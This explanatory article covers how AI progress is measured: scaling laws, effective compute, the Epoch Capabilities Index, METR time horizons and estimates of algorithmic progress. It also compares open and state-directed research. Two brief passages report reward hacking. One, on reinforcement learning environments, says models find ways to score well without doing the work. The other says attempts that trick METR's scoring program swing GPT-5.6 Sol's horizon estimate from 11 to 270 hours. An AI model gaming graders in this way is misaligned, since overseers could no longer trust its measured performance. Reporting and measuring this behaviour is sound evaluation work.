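# How much room AI methods have left to improve, and whether open or state-directed research advances faster

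## What AI progress is made of, and who directs it

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means that AI systems can do more over time and that building a system with a given ability costs less. Most recent growth in ability has come from large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and that developers then train further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. People who forecast AI progress disagree on two linked questions. The first is how much the methods behind today's models can still improve. The second is whether discovery is faster when many laboratories build on one another's published work or when a government sets the goal and provides the budget.

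A model's performance depends on four inputs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Data is the text, images and tasks it learns from. Algorithms are the design of the network and the procedure that trains it. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses to answer. These inputs partly substitute for one another, so a better score at the frontier (the most capable models at a given date) does not by itself show which input improved.

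### How developers build and run a model

A neural network contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes pretraining on 45 trillion tokens of text and images.

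The later stages of training are shorter and more specialised. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published each step. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the base models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens from a more specialised mix, and then on another 50 or 100 billion to teach them to handle long documents. Post-training followed. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates worked answers, and in preference optimisation, it learns to favour the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, and training makes the behaviour that led to correct answers more likely.

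Reinforcement learning of this kind needs tasks for the model to attempt and a grader to score the results. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI. The common algorithms compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task it always or never solves. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 to 3% before training on a task. The grader also has to be hard to trick, because models find ways to score well without doing the work. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to make.

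Most of the compute in AI research seems to go on finding out what works. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the resources used at each stage of developing Olmo 3. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.05 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor chip). The reasoning version's own post-training took about 97,000, and most of the energy it used went on generating attempts, which averaged over 10,000 tokens each. Experiments, failed runs and trials of alternative settings made up 82% of the project's 8.34 million GPU-hours, excluding synthetic data generation. Olmo 3 is a modest project by frontier standards, but Morrison and colleagues cite a separate estimate, based on company finances, that final training runs take only 10 to 23% of research compute at three major AI companies.

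Operators can improve a model's performance after it is in use by using more inference compute, so that it writes a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares a model with 1.6 trillion parameters to one with 284 billion. With a larger thinking budget, the smaller model got results comparable to the larger one's on reasoning tasks. It still did worse on tests of knowledge, because extra thinking cannot supply facts that the model never stored.

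The balance of training compute has shifted from pretraining toward post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most developers used to spend about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, new techniques for training models to reason let developers cut pretraining roughly tenfold at the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as an earlier model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. These figures are rough and vary with the benchmark.

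### The scaling law

For pretraining alone, researchers have a formula that links the inputs to the result. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their results with this equation:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pretraining loss, the average error of the model's predictions on text it has not seen; lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the error that even a perfect predictor would make because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the additional error from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the additional error from limited training data. Researchers have to estimate the constants A, B, a and b from training runs.

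The constants in the 2022 paper were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had made matters worse. Their own fit is:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The older rounded values still appear in some papers, such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The new values are also very uncertain, especially the 2,085, which has a standard error of about 1,300.

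Training compute is approximately 6 × N × D, so with fixed compute, a larger model must see fewer tokens. Loss is lowest when a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b, because shifting a little compute between size and data then no longer changes it. Since a and b are nearly equal, the errors from limited size and limited data should also be nearly equal at this point. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, was far from it. The corrected formula gives Gopher about 0.05 of error from limited size and 0.13 from limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues used a similar amount of compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives Chinchilla about 0.08 for each error, and it beat Gopher across a large range of tests.

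By the same arithmetic, a tenfold rise in compute, split evenly between model size and data, removes about a third of the reducible error. For Chinchilla, a hundredfold rise would cut that error from 0.16 to 0.07 and leave the irreducible 1.82 unchanged. The equation has no point at which returns stop, but each further step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and removes less error.

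Forecasters should be careful with the formula outside the range where researchers fitted it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested it on runs larger than those used for fitting and found that its predictions grew worse as the gap in compute widened. The optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss for a given training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers who expect heavy use therefore train smaller models for much longer. At 20 tokens per parameter, the larger Olmo 3 model would have received 640 billion tokens, a small fraction of what it was actually trained on. The formula also covers only prediction error in pretraining and has no term for reinforcement learning or inference compute.

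### Effective compute

Better methods reduce the training compute needed to reach a given capability, which is usually called algorithmic progress. Suppose an old method needs 3 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain test score and a new method needs 10^24. The old method needs three times as much compute to match the new one, so the new method's compute-equivalent gain is three. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, which puts better methods and more hardware on the same scale. A laboratory that uses 10^25 FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, as if it had kept the old method and used three times the compute.

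The factor of three is less certain than it seems, because it may change with the test used to measure it. According to DeepSeek's reports on two of its models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, while the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion and trained on 45 trillion. By the rule of 6 × N × D, counting only active parameters, the newer model took a little under half the pretraining compute. Before post-training, it scores higher on HumanEval, a programming test (79.4 against 76.8), which suggests a more than twofold efficiency gain. But it scores lower on a test of factual recall (42.3 against 55.2), so that comparison establishes no gain.

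The word "algorithmic" can also mislead. Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses "software progress" instead and argues that much of the measured gain probably comes from better training data. It adds that some improvements give a larger multiplier at high compute than at low, so no single number can describe them.

### Three meanings of "exhausted"

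Someone who calls today's methods exhausted may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one can leave the others untouched.

The claim may be that more scale no longer helps. In scaling-law terms, this would mean either that the reducible error has become negligible or that further falls in loss no longer bring useful abilities. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts how GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 with less pretraining compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, seemed to confirm headlines that scaling was dead. Epoch AI argued instead that post-training then offered a better return, and that OpenAI lacked the time, data and experimental compute to apply it to a larger model. A company can move its spending to a cheaper source of gains while the old source still works, so GPT-5's smaller pretraining budget is weak evidence that scale no longer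 helps.

A different claim is that no better algorithms remain to be found. If that were true, the multiplier in effective compute would stop growing, but capability could still rise with budgets and data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, describes two schools of thought. One holds that researchers very quickly get close to the highest efficiency their data and hardware allow. The other holds that many improvements remain undiscovered, and that they would take thousands of person-years to find and would together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The essay's author leans towards the first view but admits to having no experience of training language models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek's report on its own model, shows how progress could continue under such a ceiling. It reports no new algorithms in post-training and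 credits essentially all the gains there to larger, more varied and more checkable sets of tasks. This is a developer's judgement about one stage of one model, and the report also describes many changes to the network's design.

The third possibility is that the whole approach cannot reach some capability, no matter how much compute is used or how efficient the training is. Such a claim has to name the capability, and steady gains on other tasks do not refute it. It also implies little about AI as a whole. The author who thinks language models are near their efficiency ceiling still sees very large room for improvement in AI, and expects a different paradigm to replace them, one that would need little compute and would not draw its abilities from training data.

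### Direction and openness

Research can be both state-directed and open. It is state-directed if a government sets its goals and budget, and open if its methods, code or models are published for others to build on. Public argument often treats the two as alternatives, as if a country had to choose between them, but there are historical examples of every combination.

| | Published results | Secret results |
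|---|---|---|
| **State direction** | Japan's Fifth Generation computer project | The Manhattan Project |
| **Private direction** | DeepSeek | OpenAI's frontier models |

Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers for AI, and its researchers published their work. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs under wartime secrecy. DeepSeek describes its methods in detail and lets anyone download its models' parameters. OpenAI discloses so little about its frontier models that Epoch AI could conclude only that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more training compute than GPT-5.

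A common mistake is to compare projects that differ in both who directs them and how secret they are. For example, comparing DeepSeek with the Manhattan Project cannot show which of these two factors accounts for a difference in speed.

Real projects can also fall between these categories. DeepSeek releases parameters and describes its designs, but it trains partly on working sessions from its employees and partners, which outsiders cannot simply recreate. The Olmo 3 team went further and released the tokens it trained on. It also used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to generate training data. A programme that uses public money or machines is not state-directed if the researchers choose the goal themselves. Secrecy also varies in degree, and buyers sometimes pay more for it. Two founders of companies that sell reinforcement learning tasks told Barber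 and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones.

Forecasters need to know both how much AI methods can still improve and whether open or state-directed research advances faster, because each answer affects what the other implies. If gains come mostly from scale, leadership will depend on budgets and chips, and publishing a method will help only those who can afford to use it. If gains come mostly from ideas that are easy to copy, then, as Epoch AI points out, other laboratories will soon match a breakthrough, and dangerous abilities will become available to people with little compute. Knowing how far methods can improve is not enough to predict who will get there or how far behind the rest will be. Forecasters also can't infer how much remains to be found from the speed of open or state-directed research.

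## How the rate of capability gain is measured

To tell whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down, researchers need to score models from different years on the same scale. They build such scales from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a rule for marking the answers. The score on a single benchmark is the simplest measure, but it may stay informative for only a year or two. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

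### Single benchmarks

A benchmark score is usually the share of problems a model solves. As models improve, scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, staying near zero while the problems are too hard, then climbing steeply, then leveling off near the top. Once the best models reach that plateau, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer show which of them is stronger. Its harder replacement starts a new scale. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a blog essay from Second Thoughts, points out that this leaves nothing on which to draw a long-term trend line.

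Benchmark scores can rise from below 10% to nearly 100% in less than a year. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and the best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reached about 75%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 88%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that by September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. The test also changed during this period. In June 2026, Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

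Faulty benchmark problems matter most near the top of the range, where only a few points separate the leading models. SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix real bugs in open-source software, using automated tests to check their code. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 of its problems, the 27.6% that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject some correct solutions, so a model could write correct code throughout and still lose many points. The audit also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems, which raises their scores. A small difference between two high scores on this benchmark may therefore have little to do with programming skill.

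### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids dependence on any one test by estimating the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

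C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it.

For example, the paper puts GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 4, the formula predicts scores of 15% for GPT-4o and 86% for GPT-5. With the same slope but a difficulty of 1.0, it predicts 96% and 99.9%. The easier benchmark is saturated, so only the harder one shows the gap clearly. Because many models have taken several benchmarks, the fit can also compare two models that never took the same one.

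Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A program starts with every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty at zero, then adjusts them until the predicted scores match the actual ones as closely as possible. It receives no release dates or training compute figures, so the method does not assume the fairly steady rise over time that appears in the results. For its published index, Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores per model.

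The scale's zero and unit have to be set by convention, because the predicted scores don't determine them. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave each difference C_m − D_b unchanged, and therefore every predicted score. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes would also leave the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. Epoch AI's published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 points on the index.

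Only the gaps between models' scores can therefore be interpreted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so any 20-point gain is a step as large as the one between those two models, but it would be meaningless to call GPT-5 "15% more capable." The gaps can also change. Globaia, which publishes a chart of the index, notes that Epoch AI refits all the scores as new results arrive, which can shift earlier scores by a few points.

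Epoch AI lists the frontier models up to June 2026 with 90% confidence intervals. The last row comes from a later edition, which Jaeho Lee describes in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed by convention |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
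| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed by convention |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | |

The gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score, so the index cannot establish which is better. It is more useful for measuring progress over longer periods, such as the frontier's 16-point rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in about 13 months.

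Epoch AI estimates that the frontier gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The earlier rate is uncertain because it relies on data going back to December 2021, and few of the early models have scores on the same tests as later ones. The uncertainty interval for GPT-4's score is more than nine points wide, which is over a year of growth at the earlier rate.

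Epoch AI's later analysis divides the same history by type of model. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, while non-reasoning models have risen by 6. On this account, progress in the older kind of model did not speed up, and a new kind that improved faster took the lead. The timing does not fit perfectly, since April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning models.

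The break itself could also be a fluke, though a real acceleration seems much more likely. Ho and colleagues wrote a procedure to search for accelerations and found one in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year, just short of their threshold of a doubling. The procedure also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that contained none, so a single detection is weak evidence. But the faster growth has lasted for more than two years, and Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in a separate series of time horizons. The size of the acceleration depends on the measure.

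One score per model also hides differences between skills. GPT-6 Astra's overall score of 166 combines 170 on mathematics benchmarks with 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower overall, at 164, but higher on software engineering, at 167. Which model leads therefore depends partly on the mix of benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that theirs probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information.

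METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR warned, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Some of the gain also came from Anthropic catching up with competitors, so the frontier may not have sped up as much. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's best model was about three points behind GPT-5 in late September 2025, and by June 2026 Anthropic had the lead.

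### Time horizons

METR measures AI capability in a familiar unit, the time a task takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a four-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human four hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

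The first step is to assemble tasks of very different lengths. The original suite drew on three collections. One has 66 single-step tasks that each take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another, HCAST, contains tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The third, RE-Bench, has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. Live Science's *AI can handle tasks twice as complex every few months* gives examples ranging from looking up a fact on Wikipedia to fixing a subtle bug in PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks.

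METR has people with the relevant skills attempt the tasks and takes the average time of the successful attempts as each task's length. Where nobody succeeded, it uses an estimate. AI models attempt the same tasks. In early 2025, they completed almost all of the tasks that take people less than four minutes and about 10% of those that take more than four hours.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

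p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × log2(h/t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h is the 50% horizon. The logarithm is the number of times t must double to reach h, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as t doubles. METR can read the horizon at any other success rate from the same curve.

Claude Opus 4.5 is a useful example. On the original suite its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The longer time is 10.7 times the shorter one, or 3.42 doublings. Over that distance the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, fall from 4 to 1. Each doubling must therefore divide the odds by 4^(1/3.42), which is 1.5. In the formula, β is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. The predicted success rates are:

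| Task length for a person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour 12 minutes | 69% |
| 2 hours 25 minutes | 60% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 40% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 31% |

Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small change in the success rate moves the horizon a lot. With this slope, a new model that solves 60% of the tasks at Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, where Opus 4.5 solves 50%, has twice the horizon. The curve reaches 99% success only when tasks are as short as about seven seconds. That figure can't be taken literally, because the suite cannot measure 99% reliability if even 1 or 2% of its tasks are broken.

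### How the start date changes the trend

To get a rate of progress, METR plots each frontier model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, but it depends heavily on where the line begins. In January 2026 METR (2026) published a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. A doubling time of d days multiplies the horizon by 2^(365/d) in a year, which gives these rates:

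| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

A horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would grow to about 17, 33 or 83 hours after a year at these rates. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling error, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Later estimates mostly put the recent doubling time at around four months, or an eightfold increase per year.

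The line from 2019 includes the slower years before reasoning models, so it will understate current growth if the acceleration lasts. The line from 2024 is based on fewer models and includes the gains from introducing reasoning training, some of which may happen only once, so a later start is not automatically better. Choosing between the lines requires judging whether whatever caused the acceleration will continue, which cannot be determined from the plot alone.

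### Weaknesses in the horizon figures

The suite has too few long tasks for today's models. Version 1.1 raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's progress report of February 2026 already describes it as nearly saturated. Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only "at least 16 hours", with a range of 8.5 to 55. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take at least 16 hours. At a doubling every four months, going from 8.5 to 55 hours would take about 11 months.

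Cheating can matter even more, because METR has to decide how to count attempts that trick the scoring program. In June 2026, it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and 270 hours if they counted as successes. A third way of counting them gave about 71 hours. The highest estimate is almost 25 times the lowest, a difference of a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

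The human timings are uncertain too, but this affects the trend much less than it affects individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that an error in the timings as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all tasks take people twice as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same.

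An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, because those people would finish faster than an ordinary expert. The horizons of the best models would then be too low, and true growth would be faster than the plot shows.

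Some doublings of the time horizon are easier to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour two years later. Much of that rise fell within the easier range, so the plot probably exaggerates how much models improved in those years compared with later ones.

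### Exponential on one scale, linear on another

The ECI and the time horizon give different impressions of much the same progress. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predict METR's horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit), using this equation:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The estimated time horizon is about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. The horizon doubles with each additional 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 ECI points, so steady growth on the index means exponential growth in task length. People who call AI progress linear and people who call it exponential may therefore agree about every model and differ only in which measure they use.

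Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure can settle such disputes. Judging whether progress is accelerating requires a scale on which one unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Benchmarks measure something related to capability, but nobody knows how closely equal gains in score correspond to equal gains in capability. Equal gaps on the ECI represent equal improvements only if the logistic curve is the right one and the benchmarks are a fair sample of what matters.

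This is a serious objection to claims about acceleration, and the evidence for the 2024 break is only as reliable as the scales it is based on. But stretching or bending a scale does not change which of two models scores higher. It also does not change the lag, the time one group of models takes to reach a score that another group has already reached, because lag is measured in months rather than points.

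### Work that is hard to check

Both the index and the original time horizon rely mainly on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains models on this kind of task, so scores may rise faster than the models' ability at other work.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. When asked to design new AI evaluations, models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical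 arguments.

Epoch AI reached a similar result with tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. A pass mark that every model misses can't show whether models are improving, just like a benchmark that every model has saturated.

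Data from inside AI companies suggest a large gap between benchmark horizons and everyday work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that models reach 80% success on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap comes from how task length is defined. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the particular field might need only a tenth as long. Employees also choose which tasks to hand over and may try harder ones as models improve, whereas a benchmark's tasks are fixed. Even if the extrapolated horizons were divided by ten to allow for expertise, they would still be about three to four times as long as Naam's estimates.

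## How algorithmic progress is measured

Researchers separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute by fixing a level of performance and calculating how much less training compute newer methods need to reach it. Estimates for language models range from about 3 times less each year to about 60 times less. Much of that spread comes from researchers using the same name for different measurements.

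### Compute-equivalent gain

In symbols, with F(P) for the training compute a method needs to reach performance P, the compute-equivalent gain is:

G(P) = F_old(P) / F_new(P)

Researchers seldom train the old method at the larger scale, so they usually infer F_old from a scaling curve. Suppose a new method removes 10% of the reducible loss at the same compute. Suppose also that each tenfold rise in compute removes a third of the old method's reducible loss, roughly as the corrected scaling law predicts. The old method then needs 10^x times as much compute to match the new one, where (2/3)^x = 0.9. This gives x = 0.26 and a gain of 1.8.

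Now suppose that a tenfold rise in compute removes only 5% of the old method's loss. The equation becomes 0.95^x = 0.9, and the gain is more than 100. The new method is no better than before, but the old method needs far more compute to match it because adding compute helps less. An estimate of algorithmic progress therefore cannot be more accurate than the estimate of how much scale helps.

Some researchers report algorithmic progress as a halving time and others as a yearly factor. If the compute needed halves every T months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year.

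| Halving time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7 |
| 8 months | 2.8 |
| 4.6 months | 6 |
| 3.6 months | 10 |
| 3 months | 16 |
| 2 months | about 60 |

### Image recognition and pretraining loss

Hernandez and Brown made the best-known early estimate in 2020. They re-implemented popular open-source image classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. This method measures progress directly, without a scaling curve, but the result depends on the performance target. Erdil and Besiroglu warned in *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022) that an easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, because early methods can reach it with a little more compute. With a hard enough target, early methods might need almost unlimited compute, so nearly all the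 progress is attributed to algorithms. The choice of target can change the estimated pace about tenfold.

Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted one statistical model to many image classifiers. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they estimated a halving time of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same approach to text. They collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text, and 231 of the models had enough information to use. They then replaced the number of parameters N and training tokens D in the scaling law with "effective" quantities that grow over time:

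N_eff = N × exp(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × exp(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. Each parameter or token contributes more in later years because methods improve. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D. The compute needed to reach a given loss therefore halves every ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) years.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of this model by how well each predicted results that were not used to fit it. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, equivalent to progress of 2.7 times a year. The 95% interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a similar range, "roughly 2-6x per year". This range is probably too narrow. The interval across the ten best versions of the model was 1.5 to 17.6 months, and a later recalculation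 with updated data gave 1.5 to 64 times a year.

In the same study, Ho and colleagues estimated that switching to the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models now use, lowered loss by 4.6%, equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute. This implies that a tenfold rise in compute lowers loss by only about 5% in their fit. Small errors in the loss therefore become large errors in the estimated gain, and their interval for the transformer runs from 3.3 to 45.7 times.

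Extending the trend over 2014 to 2023 implies that better methods had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more compute. No pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000 times. The 22,000 figure is extrapolated from many smaller differences and assumes that a method's gain is the same at every scale.

### Frontier models

In their *Rosetta Stone* paper of December 2025, Ho and colleagues replaced loss with the capability scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

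C = k × ln F + q

The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute, and q measures the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models that differ in size but share the same algorithms and data. Only three such families had enough results, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models not trained on another model's outputs (distilled), q rose by 0.297 a year. Compute would have to rise by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year to produce the same gain.

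The result is very sensitive to k. LLaMA 2's k of 0.20 gives a yearly factor of 4, while LLaMA 3.1's k of 0.12 gives 20. Ho and colleagues could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 gained so little from compute, so they trusted it less but had no strong reason to leave it out. Across the three families, the full range of the yearly factor is 1 to 50.

They also tried other choices:

- Following the models with the best methods, rather than those with the highest scores, gave 9 times a year.
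- Including distilled models gave 5.
- Estimating k from all models together gave 2.7 or 3.5, depending on which frontier they followed. They considered these figures too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope credits compute with some of what the methods achieved.

### Catching up

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, reports much higher figures in his essay *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He measured how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls after a model first reaches it. He used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025, and the models' scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score threshold, he kept only the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier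 one and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, was about 60-fold.

This method needs no assumption about how much scale helps, but each line is based on only a few models. One threshold produced a rate of 30,000 times a year. Ho and colleagues give an example of how such figures arise. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a 244-million-fold improvement in a year. More likely, Grok 4 used an unusual amount of compute for its ability.

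A critic suggested that two models with very high training compute, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, accounted for Scher's result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so the high rate does not depend on them. His overall forecast for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Ho and colleagues had made a similar direct comparison and found a median of about 10, but they put it in an appendix because they considered it unreliable.

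### The price of an answer

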